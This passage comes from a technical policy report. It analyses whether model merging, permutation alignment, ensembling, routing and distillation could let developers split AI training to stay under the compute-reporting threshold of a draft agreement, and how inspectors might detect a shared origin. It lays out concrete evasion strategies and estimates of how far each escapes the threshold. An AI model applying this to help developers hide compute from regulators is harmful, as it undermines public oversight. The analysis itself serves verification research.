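where FF_i is the feedforward part of branch *i* and g_i is the influence the router gives it. In the main version, the router gives two branches some influence and the rest none. It has to learn how to choose, so the whole merged model goes through a further stage of joint training.

The researchers started from Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. They trained branches on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, added the original model as a fourth, and trained the merged model on another 80 billion tokens. The merged model averaged 47.9 over a range of benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for Llama 2 7B and 44.5 for an ordinary version of Llama 2 7B trained on all the same data. A branch-train-merge ensemble of the branches scored 43.4, but it did not get the final stage of training.

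When the researchers cut each branch's feedforward parts into pieces and built every expert from pieces of several branches, the average score in a shorter test fell from 34.7 to 22.2. This suggests that it helps to keep the branches' feedforward parts separate. Freezing those parts during the final stage made almost no difference to the average, so a merged model can contain large blocks of weights copied exactly from its branches.

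By the usual formula, the mathematics and code branches took a little under 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, the Wikipedia branch about 2 × 10^21 and the final stage about 5 × 10^21. Each run falls below the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues' draft would require a report, but together they total about 2.4 × 10^22. The final stage is harder to hide than a simple average, because it brings all the branches together for a substantial training run.

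Branch-Train-MiX still averages the attention parts, so it presumably still needs a common ancestor, though Sukhbaatar and colleagues did not try it without one. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, found that even branches of one public model diverged too much to merge easily when they trained freely on different data. They therefore froze the attention parts and the original feedforward parts, and trained only a new feedforward part for each dataset. The combined model did 10.1% better on average than earlier merging methods over 31 tasks. Freezing also leaves those weights identical in every branch, so the common origin would be obvious unless the developer disguised it.

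### What one branch reveals about the total

Suppose inspectors obtain one finished branch and can work out how much computation lies behind it, counting both the seed phase and the branch's own training. They want to know how much the whole project could have used. Let *s* be the share of the total that went into the seed phase, and suppose that *k* branches split the rest equally. One branch then has s + (1 − s)/k of the total behind it, and the total is larger by a factor of

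1 / (s + (1 − s)/k) = k / (1 + (k − 1)s)

| Share in the seed phase | 8 branches | 64 branches | Limit with very many branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 64 | none |
| 10% | 4.7 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the seed phase takes up a share s of the total computation, the total can be at most 1/s times the computation behind any one branch, because every branch builds on the entire seed phase. This holds even if the branches are unequal and inspectors find a short one. If averaging needs a seed phase of at least 60% of the total, a developer who keeps the computation behind each branch below a threshold can use no more than 1.7 times that threshold in total.

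Knowing the ancestor helps inspectors even when the seed phase is short. Suppose a developer puts 10% of the computation into the seed phase and trains eight branches. If a rule counts every run separately, each run can stay within the threshold while the total reaches 8.9 times the threshold. If the rule adds the seed phase to each branch, the total can reach at most 4.7 times the threshold.

These factors assume that the seed phase takes 60–70% of the computation and that inspectors count it towards the total. Li and colleagues found that this share worked best for a fixed amount of computation, but a shorter seed phase may still give an evader an acceptable model. A developer who starts from a public base model doesn't have to run the seed phase, and if inspectors leave it out, the factor goes back up to *k*.

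It is also unclear whether the requirement applies to the project's total computation or to each branch's own history. The difference is large, but Li and colleagues tested different seed phases only with eight branches, so their results can't settle the question. With eight branches and a seed phase that uses 60% of the project's computation, the shared part makes up 92% of the computation in each branch's history. If averaging requires 92% of each branch's history to be shared, a project with 64 branches could use 5.8 times as much computation as is in any one branch's history. Frankle and colleagues' percentages are also shares of a single network's history. Their ImageNet classifiers had to share 16–20% of it, and a project with eight branches that shared only the first 20% would use 6.6 times the computation in one branch's history.

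The assumption most likely to fail is that the developer merges only once. In their largest experiment, Li and colleagues trained 64 branches in four rounds, and from the second round on, each new branch started from a weighted average of earlier ones. As an ensemble, the branches performed about as well as an ordinary 1.3-billion-weight model, with 2,565 hours of chip time instead of 6,144. A branch from the last round built on the training of many earlier branches, so the seed phase and its own training would account for only part of the computation behind it.

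Low-communication training takes repeated merging much further. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, several sites train copies of one model separately. Sukhbaatar and colleagues describe how the system then averages the changes in their weights and adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. All the sites continue from the result, so every synchronisation produces a new common ancestor that incorporates training from all of them. Eight equal sites could together use almost eight times the computation of one site, with hardly any seed phase. Inspectors would learn very little about such a project from a declaration of the first checkpoint. They would also need the later synchronised checkpoints, or evidence that the sites regularly exchanged weights.

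## Aligning independently trained networks so that they can be averaged

Permutation alignment, the reordering of one network's units to match another's, might let a developer average networks with no common ancestor. If it worked for large language models, the argument's first premise would be false. So far it has worked mainly for small image classifiers, many of them made unusually wide, and has come fairly close to working for small language models.

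### Reordering units with matrices

Suppose one layer of a network turns an input x into σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a function such as relu that acts on each unit separately. The next layer multiplies the result by another matrix, V. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying a list by P only changes the order of its entries. To reorder the hidden units, an engineer replaces W with PW, b with Pb, and V with VPᵀ. Since Pᵀ undoes the reordering, the output stays the same:

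VPᵀσ(PWx + Pb) = VPᵀPσ(Wx + b) = Vσ(Wx + b)

In a deep network, the units in the previous layer may also be reordered. If Q is the permutation matrix for that layer, W becomes PWQᵀ, where P reorders the rows of W and Qᵀ reorders its columns. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10^55,109 equivalent arrangements of ResNet-50 in *Git Re-Basin*.

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these rearrangements explain the barriers between independently trained networks. Informally, they proposed that the units of most solutions found by ordinary training can be reordered so that no barrier lies between any two of the solutions. On this view, these solutions occupy different basins, or regions of low loss, only because their units are in different orders, and the right reordering would put them all in one basin.

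Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is almost impossible to refute by experiment, because a failed search leaves nearly all of the possible reorderings untried. They did construct a pair of good solutions that no reordering can connect. This pair doesn't contradict the conjecture, because ordinary training did not produce it, but it does mean that any success depends on which solutions the training method tends to find.

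### Weight matching in *Git Re-Basin*

Two units probably do the same job if their weights are similar. Suppose a layer in network A has two units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the same layer in network B has units with weights (0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives a similarity score for each pair of units. The total score is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 with B's units in their original order and 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 after a swap, so B's units should change places.

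In a deep network, reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the best order for each layer depends on the orders of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best combination is NP-hard in networks with more than two layers, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly for large cases. They therefore settled for a good combination, which their weight-matching algorithm finds one layer at a time:

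1. Leave all of B's units in their original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and hold the order of every other layer fixed.
3. Score every unit of A in that layer against every unit of B, counting both incoming and outgoing weights.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder B's units to match. Fast, exact algorithms exist for this smaller problem.
5. Go through the other hidden layers in the same way, in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

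The algorithm usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes and needs no training data. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried pairing units that respond similarly to the same inputs, which worked about as well. A third method learns which units to pair by repeatedly testing the averaged network on training data. It gave the lowest barriers but took far more computation.

They trained pairs of networks from different random initializations, with the data in different orders. The table shows what alignment achieved. The two widths for VGG-16 and ResNet-20 come from a summary by Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*

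| Network | Training images | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward network | MNIST | none |
| VGG-16, standard width | CIFAR-10 | remains |
| VGG-16, 4 times as wide | CIFAR-10 | low |
| ResNet-20, standard width | CIFAR-10 | remains |
| ResNet-20, 32 times as wide | CIFAR-10 | none |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 67% lower than without alignment |

On MNIST, the averaged network even had a lower test loss than either parent. But the ResNet-20 result required a much wider network. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the widening increased ResNet-20 from 274,000 weights to about 280 million, or about 5,600 for each of the 50,000 training images.

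Alignment failed at standard width. Kwok and colleagues likewise found that reordering did not help two ResNet-20s that had started from the same random initialization. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that either their algorithms fail to find the right order in narrow networks, or such networks differ in ways that no reordering can fix. Alignment also failed early in training, and the barriers between their feedforward networks fell only gradually during training. However, Ainsworth and colleagues cite concurrent work in which the order found at the end of training also connected the two networks at initialization.

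### Restoring the signals of an averaged network

Matched units rarely respond in exactly the same way, and averaging them weakens their signals. If two signals have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, their mean has (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance. At a correlation of 0.5, three-quarters of the variance is left. If every layer lost as much, a signal would have about 6% of its original variance after ten layers.

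REPAIR, a method Jordan and colleagues published in 2022, restores the statistics of the units' signals after averaging. This is especially simple in networks with BatchNorm, a component that records the mean and variance of each unit's signal during training and uses them to rescale the signal. The parents' records don't fit the averaged network, so the engineer deletes them and runs the training images through the network once to record new ones. This requires some data but no retraining. The rescaling step in the curved-path methods has a similar purpose, because averaging also reduces the variance of the weights, as Yao and colleagues explain.

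According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025), the barrier-free ResNets in *Git Re-Basin* were modified to use a different kind of normalization, and REPAIR extended the result to networks with BatchNorm.

### Why transformers need more than reordering

Modern language models are transformers, which an engineer can rearrange in many more ways than the networks above without changing what they compute. Theus and colleagues describe four classes of rearrangement. Two independently trained transformers may differ in any of these ways, and reordering deals with only one. Earlier attempts to align transformers, including the language model BERT, lowered the barriers without removing them.

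Permutations are enough for the feedforward parts, whose hidden units work separately, as in simpler networks.

Semi-permutations also let an engineer split a relu unit into two units that each carry a share of the original signal, because relu(x) = relu(αx) + relu((1 − α)x) for any α between 0 and 1. Attention heads run in parallel and their outputs are summed, so they can also be reordered or split.

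Orthogonal transformations, which are rotations and reflections, apply to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Apart from the layers themselves, the only nonlinear step that acts on this list is normalization, which in its simplest form divides the list by its magnitude. Rotation doesn't change the magnitude. For example, a quarter turn changes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have magnitude 5. An engineer can therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust the layers to read and write in the new directions. Two networks could store the same information along different directions, and then no reordering would line them up.

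An attention head compares tokens using a query matrix and a key matrix, but only their product affects the result. Any invertible transformation of the query matrix therefore leaves the result unchanged if the key matrix is transformed to cancel it, as when every query weight is doubled and every key weight is halved. Theus and colleagues deal with this by comparing the products instead of the separate matrices.

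To align the networks, they first adapt weight matching to reorder the feedforward units and attention heads and to rotate the residual stream. They then refine the alignment using training data, which they call learned matching. In each iteration, the algorithm averages network A with the rearranged network B in proportions between 40:60 and 60:40, measures the averaged network's loss on a batch of data, and adjusts the rearrangement to reduce that loss. A's weights stay fixed, and B changes only in ways that preserve its output.

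The vision transformers in the experiments had six layers and, by a rough count, 3 million weights. Theus and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The language models were small versions of GPT-2 with six layers and about 45 million weights, trained on BookCorpus, a collection of books. The table gives the loss barriers.

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
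|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching units by their responses | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching with permutations only in the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Theus and colleagues present these as the first low- and zero-barrier paths between independently trained vision transformers and GPT-2 models. The zero-barrier paths are between vision transformers. For GPT-2, a barrier of 0.41 means that the worst mixture's perplexity is about 1.5 times what would be expected from the parents' losses. That is far below the 77 times found without alignment, but a developer would be unlikely to accept it in a finished model.

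The data helped mainly by improving the rotation of the residual stream. Learned matching made modest corrections to that rotation and left the reorderings from weight matching essentially unchanged. It still needed weight matching as a starting point. When the researchers skipped weight matching, barriers remained in the vision transformers even after 15 passes through the training data, whereas one or two passes otherwise removed them. A better method that needs no data may therefore be possible, if someone can find the right rotation from the weights alone.

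Theus and colleagues also aligned vision transformers of different widths, with residual streams of 256 and 512 numbers. A rotation can place the smaller stream inside the larger one, and some mixtures weighted toward the larger model had no excess loss. Two sites might therefore not need to agree on the exact size of their networks, though the test covered only one pair of small designs.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, repeated the language-model experiment on five collections of text, using GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights. After learned matching, the straight-line barriers ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 for models trained with the optimizer AdamW, and from 0.18 to 0.43 with Muon, a newer optimizer. The barrier on BookCorpus was 0.34 with AdamW, so the remaining barrier does not seem to be specific to one training setup.

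Zhang and colleagues reduced the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06 by adding a bend to the path. The bend is a complete set of weights that their algorithm learns from training data, so a developer who used it would in effect be training a third model, as with the curved paths between image classifiers.

### Averaging very wide networks without alignment

Making networks wider can also remove most of the barrier without any reordering. Ito and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers of increasing width from different random seeds and averaged each pair directly. The accuracy of the averages rose steadily with width, and at the largest widths they were nearly as accurate as the original networks. Earlier evidence had suggested that even wide networks need either alignment or a common ancestor.

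The loss improved in line with accuracy only after the researchers applied temperature calibration. A classifier produces a score for each category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Calibration multiplies all the scores by a single number before the softmax step, which changes the network's confidence but not which category scores highest. The researchers chose the number for each network using a fifth of the test images and measured the loss on the rest.

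The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the averaged network lost compared with its parents, with and without weight matching before averaging.

| Network | Width | Images | Loss without alignment | Loss after weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 16 times | MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Feedforward | 16 times | Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | 16 times | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
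| ResNet-20 | 32 times | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Only two of the four unaligned averages meet Frankle and colleagues' two-point standard for having no barrier. But weight matching made three of the four results worse, which suggests that the unaligned averages work for a different reason.

In very wide networks, each parent uses only a small part of its available space. Most units hardly respond to anything, and the few active units of one parent rarely coincide with those of the other. The weights of each parent also nearly ignore the other's signals, a property that Ito and colleagues call reciprocal orthogonality. Suppose that a_A and a_B are the parents' signals after the first layer and W_A and W_B are their weights in the second. The second layer of the average then computes

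½(W_A + W_B) · ½(a_A + a_B) = ¼(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + W_A a_B + W_B a_A)

Reciprocal orthogonality makes the last two terms almost zero. The remaining terms are a weakened sum of the two parents' separate computations, and the ReLU that follows roughly preserves this sum because the parents' active units barely overlap. The average therefore behaves like an ensemble of the two parents, but its signals shrink further at each layer. In a feedforward network with three hidden layers, the final scores are one-eighth of the parents' mean scores, and calibration corrects for this.

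This kind of merging depends on how the parents were trained. The researchers used fairly strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and encourages a network to use few directions. When they reduced it to a thirtieth of its usual strength, large barriers appeared between the parent networks for both VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

It also wastes a lot of computation. A network 16 times as wide as the standard one has about 256 times as many weights, whereas an ensemble of two standard networks has only twice as many. By this scaling, the widened VGG-11 has about 2.4 billion weights, assuming the usual version for small images. Independently trained image classifiers of that size can be averaged, but they were trained on a small set of photographs that a network with 9 million weights already classifies well. Large language models are also wide, but they have to store far more, so they may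 have much less unused capacity.

### Keeping two networks apart at smaller widths

If separation makes averaging work, an engineer can try to create it by reordering a network's units. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) presents a method that searches for the order of B's units that interferes least with A. The method moves B's active units into positions that A barely uses, whereas weight matching puts similar units in the same positions.

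For hidden layer ℓ, the version that uses only weights looks for the permutation matrix P that minimises

‖W_A,ℓ+1 P W_B,ℓ‖² + ‖W_B,ℓ+1 Pᵀ W_A,ℓ‖²

Here W_A,ℓ and W_B,ℓ are the weights leading into the layer, W_A,ℓ+1 and W_B,ℓ+1 are the weights leading out of it, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term measures how strongly A's outgoing weights would respond to signals from B, and the second measures the reverse. Another version replaces the incoming weights with the units' responses to 1% of the training images and doesn't need their labels. Unlike weight matching, both versions can treat each layer independently.

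Finding the exact minimum is again too hard, so the algorithm starts from a relaxed problem in which a unit of B may be spread over several positions. It repeatedly finds the complete reordering that looks most promising and moves part of the way towards it. At the end, it rounds the result to a proper permutation.

The table gives test accuracies in percent, averaged over three pairs of parent networks. The parents in each pair trained on the same images but from different random seeds.

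| Network and images | Parents | Plain average | Weight matching | New method, weights only | New method, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, 512 units per layer, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Feedforward, 512 units per layer, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9 | 72.5 | 82.9 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| VGG-11, standard width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
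| VGG-11, twice as wide, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 | 73.2 |

The feedforward networks are a sixteenth as wide as those that needed no reordering, and VGG-11 needs no extra width on CIFAR-10. ResNet-20 still has to be many times wider than usual. The averages mostly match their parents, and the few that perform better do so by less than the variation between pairs.

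Most studies of alignment give both networks the same training data, but Ito and colleagues also merged networks trained on entirely different images. In one test, one parent learned handwritten digits from MNIST and the other learned clothing from Fashion-MNIST. In two other tests, one parent learned the first five categories of CIFAR-10 and the other learned the last five. Here they added the reordered weights instead of averaging them, which keeps the signals from shrinking. If the parents' computations don't interfere with each other, the merged network's scores are the sum of the parents' scores.

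The new method merged ResNet-20s, 16 times as wide as usual, into a network that reached 83.3% accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the parents and 65.3% for a competing method that matches units by both weights and responses. In the other tests, the new method scored slightly below the ensemble but well above every other merging method. Weight matching did worse than a plain average in all three tests, presumably because networks that have learned different tasks have fewer similar units to match.

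The test was easier than it sounds because the merged network had only five outputs, each standing for two categories. One output stood for both "aeroplane" and "dog", for example, so the network never had to distinguish one half of the data from the other. A parent that classified its own half perfectly and guessed on the other half would score 60%. The merged network scored higher, so it had clearly kept much of what both parents had learned. But ordinary ResNet-20s of the same width, trained on all the images, reached 91.9% while distinguishing all ten categories.

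Ainsworth and colleagues had tried a milder division of the data. They trained one ResNet-20 on 20% of the CIFAR-100 examples from the first 50 categories and 80% of those from the last 50, and trained a second on the rest. After weight matching, the best mixture of their weights had a lower test loss than either network, though not a higher accuracy. It did worse than both an ensemble of the two and a single network trained on all the data.

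### How far alignment loosens the requirement

These experiments fall furthest short of a compute threshold in the size of their language models. Theus and colleagues' GPT-2 models had about 45 million weights, and Llama 3 405B has some 9,000 times as many. By the usual formula, each of Zhang and colleagues' smaller models took a little under 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, less than one five-millionth of the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. None of these studies tried to align two independently pretrained language models with a billion weights or more. A failed attempt at that size would be much stronger evidence for the first premise than the lack of any attempt.

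In 2022, ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its standard width before reordering removed the barrier on CIFAR-10. By 2026, a different kind of reordering worked at half that width. Since the width requirement has loosened this quickly in image classifiers, it may loosen in language models too. For now, though, the premise that averaged models need a common ancestor still holds in practice.

A developer who splits a training run also needs the merged model to be better than its parents. If two sites train on the same data and their average merely matches them, the second site's computation has added almost nothing. Merging is useful when each site learns something different, but the only evidence for that case comes from image classifiers. Theus and colleagues merged only transformers trained on the same task and left different tasks for future work. Li and colleagues' plain averages fell short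 of an ordinary model even though the branches shared a seed checkpoint, and there is little reason to expect independently trained models to do better.

Alignment takes too little computation to deter many developers. The number of steps in each iteration of the reciprocal-orthogonality search is proportional to the cube of the layer's width. A layer with 16,384 units needs about 4 × 10^12 steps per iteration, so 10,000 iterations in each of 100 such layers would take roughly 4 × 10^18 steps. That is far below the draft agreement's reporting level of 10^22 FLOP.

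Learned matching for transformers takes more compute, because it runs data through the mixed network many times. In the GPT-2 experiment, it used a quarter of one pass through the text, or 5% of the five passes used to train each parent. At the same share, aligning two models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP each would take about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer would have to bring both models together for this computation, which would be large enough to need its own report if the agreement counted alignment as training.

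## Ways to combine models that need no common ancestor

The first premise concerns weight averaging, but a developer can also combine unrelated models in other ways. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested averaging and two of the alternatives. They trained language models with 300 million weights on the same 200 million tokens of web text, from different random initializations and with the data in different orders. A single model scored an average of 58.5% on three multiple-choice tests. Averaging the weights of two models gave 35.4%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, whereas combining the predictions of two models gave 60.4%.

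This supports the first premise. It also weakens the third, which says that developers can't cheaply do without the ancestor.

### Ensembles of unrelated models

In their ensembles, Kim and colleagues combined the models' predictions by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, so with *K* models the combined probability of a token *v* is proportional to

(p₁(v) × p₂(v) × … × p_K(v))^(1/K)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and two models give the first one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The geometric mean is 0.60 for that token and 0.24 for the other, or 71% and 29% after rescaling. The calculation doesn't use the models' weights, so the models need no common ancestor. An ensemble of eight reached a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of the same size. The researchers estimated that enlarging a single model without limit would only lower the loss to 3.43 on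 the same data.

Models from different families are harder to combine, partly because they divide text into different tokens. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that get around this, GaC and UniTE, on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models fine-tuned for different tasks. The ensembles averaged only 44.1 and 42.2 on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed answers and false ones. The models not fine-tuned for a task probably outweighed the one that was. The branch-train-merge ensembles reduced this problem by giving more influence to whichever branch predicted the text best.

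Ensembling adds little or no training, but the developer has to run every model for every token. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) points out that one copy of a frontier open-weight model takes terabytes of memory and many chips. Running eight models of that size might be acceptable for a few important internal tasks, but hardly for a mass-market service.

An ensemble keeps its parents' weights intact, so inspectors who found one could examine each model in it. The models share no common ancestor, so the evidence of coordination would be that someone runs them together.

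### Routing between whole models

A router is a small program that reads each request and chooses one model to answer it. The models can have different ancestors and architectures, and can run in different countries. The developer has to build the router and keep all the models available, but only one large model runs per request. As with an ensemble, every parent model is kept unchanged.

This report has less evidence on routing between whole language models than on the other methods. Song and Zheng mention a 2026 comparison of ensembling, merging and routing, but it covers small add-on experts. In a study by Chen and colleagues, Qwen models that were each fine-tuned for one of six tasks averaged an F1 of 84.4 on their own tasks. A router that always chose the right model would match that score, which is well above that of any merged or fused model in the study.

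With routing, however, each answer draws only on the training of the chosen model. Ten models trained just below a compute threshold could cover more subjects than one, but routing would not make any of them better at its own subject. Routing is therefore a poor substitute for a larger training run if the regulator is worried about the hardest things a model can do.

### Fusing models with different architectures

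Llama, Qwen and Mistral models differ in the number and shape of their layers, so a given weight in one may have no counterpart in another. Most earlier attempts to fuse such models involved training one to imitate the others. Chen and colleagues instead tried to transfer knowledge directly between weights. They used adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model during fine-tuning while the original weights stay fixed.

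Their adapters change a weight matrix by adding the product BA, where A and B are much smaller matrices. The method, called HeteroFusion, starts from one model's adapter and leaves its A alone. A separate network reads the adapters of all the models, pairs up parts that have the same function, filters out conflicting signals and computes a correction ΔB. The fused adapter is then

(B + αΔB)A

where α controls the size of the correction. The researchers trained this network on 300 examples from each task, so it needs very little computation compared with pre-training, and the result runs as a single model.

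In the main test with several model families, the receiving model was Llama 3.1 8B, with an adapter for picking out names and other details in text about films. The other five adapters, three from Qwen models and two from Mistral models, were each trained for a different task. The fused model averaged an F1 of 71.3 over all six tasks, compared with 60.3 for FuseLLM, an earlier method based on imitation.

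Much of that score seems to come from the training examples. When Chen and colleagues adapted Llama on the same small set of examples, without any other models, it scored 67.6. Adding the Qwen adapters raised this to 71.4. Llama models fine-tuned separately for each task averaged 78.4. On GLUE, a broader collection of language tasks, HeteroFusion beat FuseLLM by only 1.2 points.

HeteroFusion doesn't need a common ancestor, but it would be of little use for splitting up a large training run. The fused model keeps all of Llama's original weights and takes only a small correction from the other adapters. It gets none of what Qwen and Mistral learned in pre-training, except the little that their adapters carry. An inspector could probably recognise Llama as the parent but would find no weights copied from the other two families.

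### Distilling several teachers into one student

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of others, the teachers. In the simplest version, the teachers generate text and the student trains on it. Alternatively, the student learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token by minimising

q(v₁) log(q(v₁)/p(v₁)) + q(v₂) log(q(v₂)/p(v₂)) + …

where q(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token *v*, p(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. The sum is zero when the two agree completely.

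Neither version copies any weights. The student learns its teachers' behaviour, but it can start from fresh random weights and have a different architecture. Of these alternatives, distillation poses the most serious problem for the argument, because the developer ends up with a single model that costs no more to run than any other of its size, and a test for a common origin in the weights should find nothing.

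Kim and colleagues distilled their ensemble of eight in this way. The teachers generated 10 billion tokens, and the researchers trained a new 300-million-weight model from scratch on nine parts generated text to one part original. The student reached a loss of 3.36, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model, and it needs an eighth of the ensemble's computation to run. It scored 62.2% on the multiple-choice tests.

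Text from the individual teachers worked better than text from the whole ensemble. Eight sites could therefore each generate a share of the text and send it to a ninth, without any site seeing another's weights. Ten billion tokens are roughly 40 gigabytes of text, which fits on a memory stick.

But part of the student's improvement didn't come from combining models. A student with only one teacher reached a loss of 3.43, about two-thirds of the way from 3.57 to 3.36, although it also trained on fewer tokens. All eight teachers had also learned from the same data, so the experiment doesn't show how well a student can absorb different knowledge from different sites.

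### How developers distil specialists now

Larger models provide evidence on that point, but their teachers usually have a common ancestor. Several developers now train specialists from one checkpoint and distil them into a single model. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, each with 250 billion weights. The KAT-Coder developers chose distillation because averaging often improved one skill while weakening another.

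Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Branch and Consolidate*. They trained six specialists from one checkpoint of a 35-billion-weight Qwen model, for skills such as general reasoning and following instructions, and then tried to combine all six skills in one model. In their method, the student model writes its own answers and the relevant specialist supplies the probabilities for each token. The table shows how much of the specialists' average improvement each approach recovered.

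| Method | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the weights | 24.1% |
| TIES | 42.3% |
| Distillation, starting from the original checkpoint | 71.4% |
| Distillation, starting from the plain average | 91.3% |
| The same, with a short second stage | 97.0% |

The full method took 585 H100-hours. Even at the chips' peak speed, that is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the reporting level in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

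Distillation improved by about 20 percentage points when the student started from the average of the teachers' weights, and that average depends on the teachers having a common ancestor. A developer who wanted to hide the connection would have to give up this improvement and pay to train a student from scratch. Liang and colleagues left teachers with different architectures for future work.

This kind of distillation also needs the teachers to be available while the student trains. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a training run whose twelve teachers could not fit into the chips' memory together, so the developers stored them nearby and loaded each one as needed. Inspectors at such a site would find all the teachers in one place. Training on recorded answers removes the need to keep the teachers available, but *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026)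 explains that the student then gets no guidance in situations that the teachers never reached.

Researchers disagree about how much that matters. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned training on recorded answers works just as well, and that merging weights recovers most of the gains. Liang and colleagues recovered only 10.7% and 24.2% with two methods of this kind. They attribute the difference to their specialists having moved much further from the common checkpoint than those in most earlier studies. Unrelated teachers would presumably be even further away, though a student that starts from random weights also trains for much longer.

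### Counting the computation

Distillation from scratch adds a large training run. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the student processed 33.4 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual formula. If the eight teachers followed the paper's rule for ensemble members, each went through its data about 32 times, using 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per teacher and 9.6 × 10^19 in total. Generating the text took perhaps another 6 × 10^18. Distillation therefore accounted for about 40% of the project's computation.

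The student's run was also five times as large as any teacher's, so it would be the first to reach a limit on single runs. If a developer kept these proportions and trained the student up to the limit, the whole project would use about 2.7 times the limit. An ensemble of eight separate runs at the limit would use eight times the limit. The researchers were trying to get the most out of scarce data and did not try to save computation, so a recipe that needs less computation may exist.

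A developer could instead use more compute to train the teachers and less to train the student, but the student may then fail to pick up most of the teachers' abilities. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained students with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, using one teacher at a time. A student trained without a teacher had a perplexity of 12.2 on held-out text. A teacher of the same size, trained on 300 billion tokens, had a perplexity of 10.2. Its student reached about 11.8, closing only a fifth of the gap.

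Two runs of equal size did worse. A teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed lowered the student's perplexity by 1%. Training a single model on 100 billion tokens, which takes less computation than the two runs with distillation, lowered it by 8%. On text from other sources, the student improved by 3.5%, still well short of the single longer run.

These results suggest that distillation is an inefficient way to pool computation when there is plenty of new text to train on. It looks better in the setting Kim and colleagues studied, where a single model has already learned most of what it can from the data. That setting may become more common, since they cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold.

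The student's run would count as training under the draft agreement. It is less clear whether the teachers' computation would count towards the student's total. Counting it would remove the advantage of splitting the work, but inspectors would need to know which teachers the developer used. They would have to get that list from training records or from the developer, because it can't be read from the student's weights.

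The table compares these methods with weight averaging.

| Method | Common ancestor needed? | Single model produced? | Weight trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Yes, in practice | Yes | Mixture of all the parents |
| Ensemble | No | No | Every parent intact |
| Routing | No | No | Every parent intact |
| HeteroFusion | No | Yes | Receiving model's original weights, no copies from the others |
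| Distillation from random weights | No | Yes | None expected |
| Distillation from a shared checkpoint | Not for distillation itself, but it helps | Yes | Descent from the checkpoint |

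## Testing from the weights whether two models share an origin

Inspectors who obtain the weights of two models can test whether both descend from the same random initial weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces two kinds of test. The exact test has a known rate of false alarms but relies on assumptions about how the developers trained the models. The robust test works without those assumptions, but its rate of false alarms is not guaranteed.

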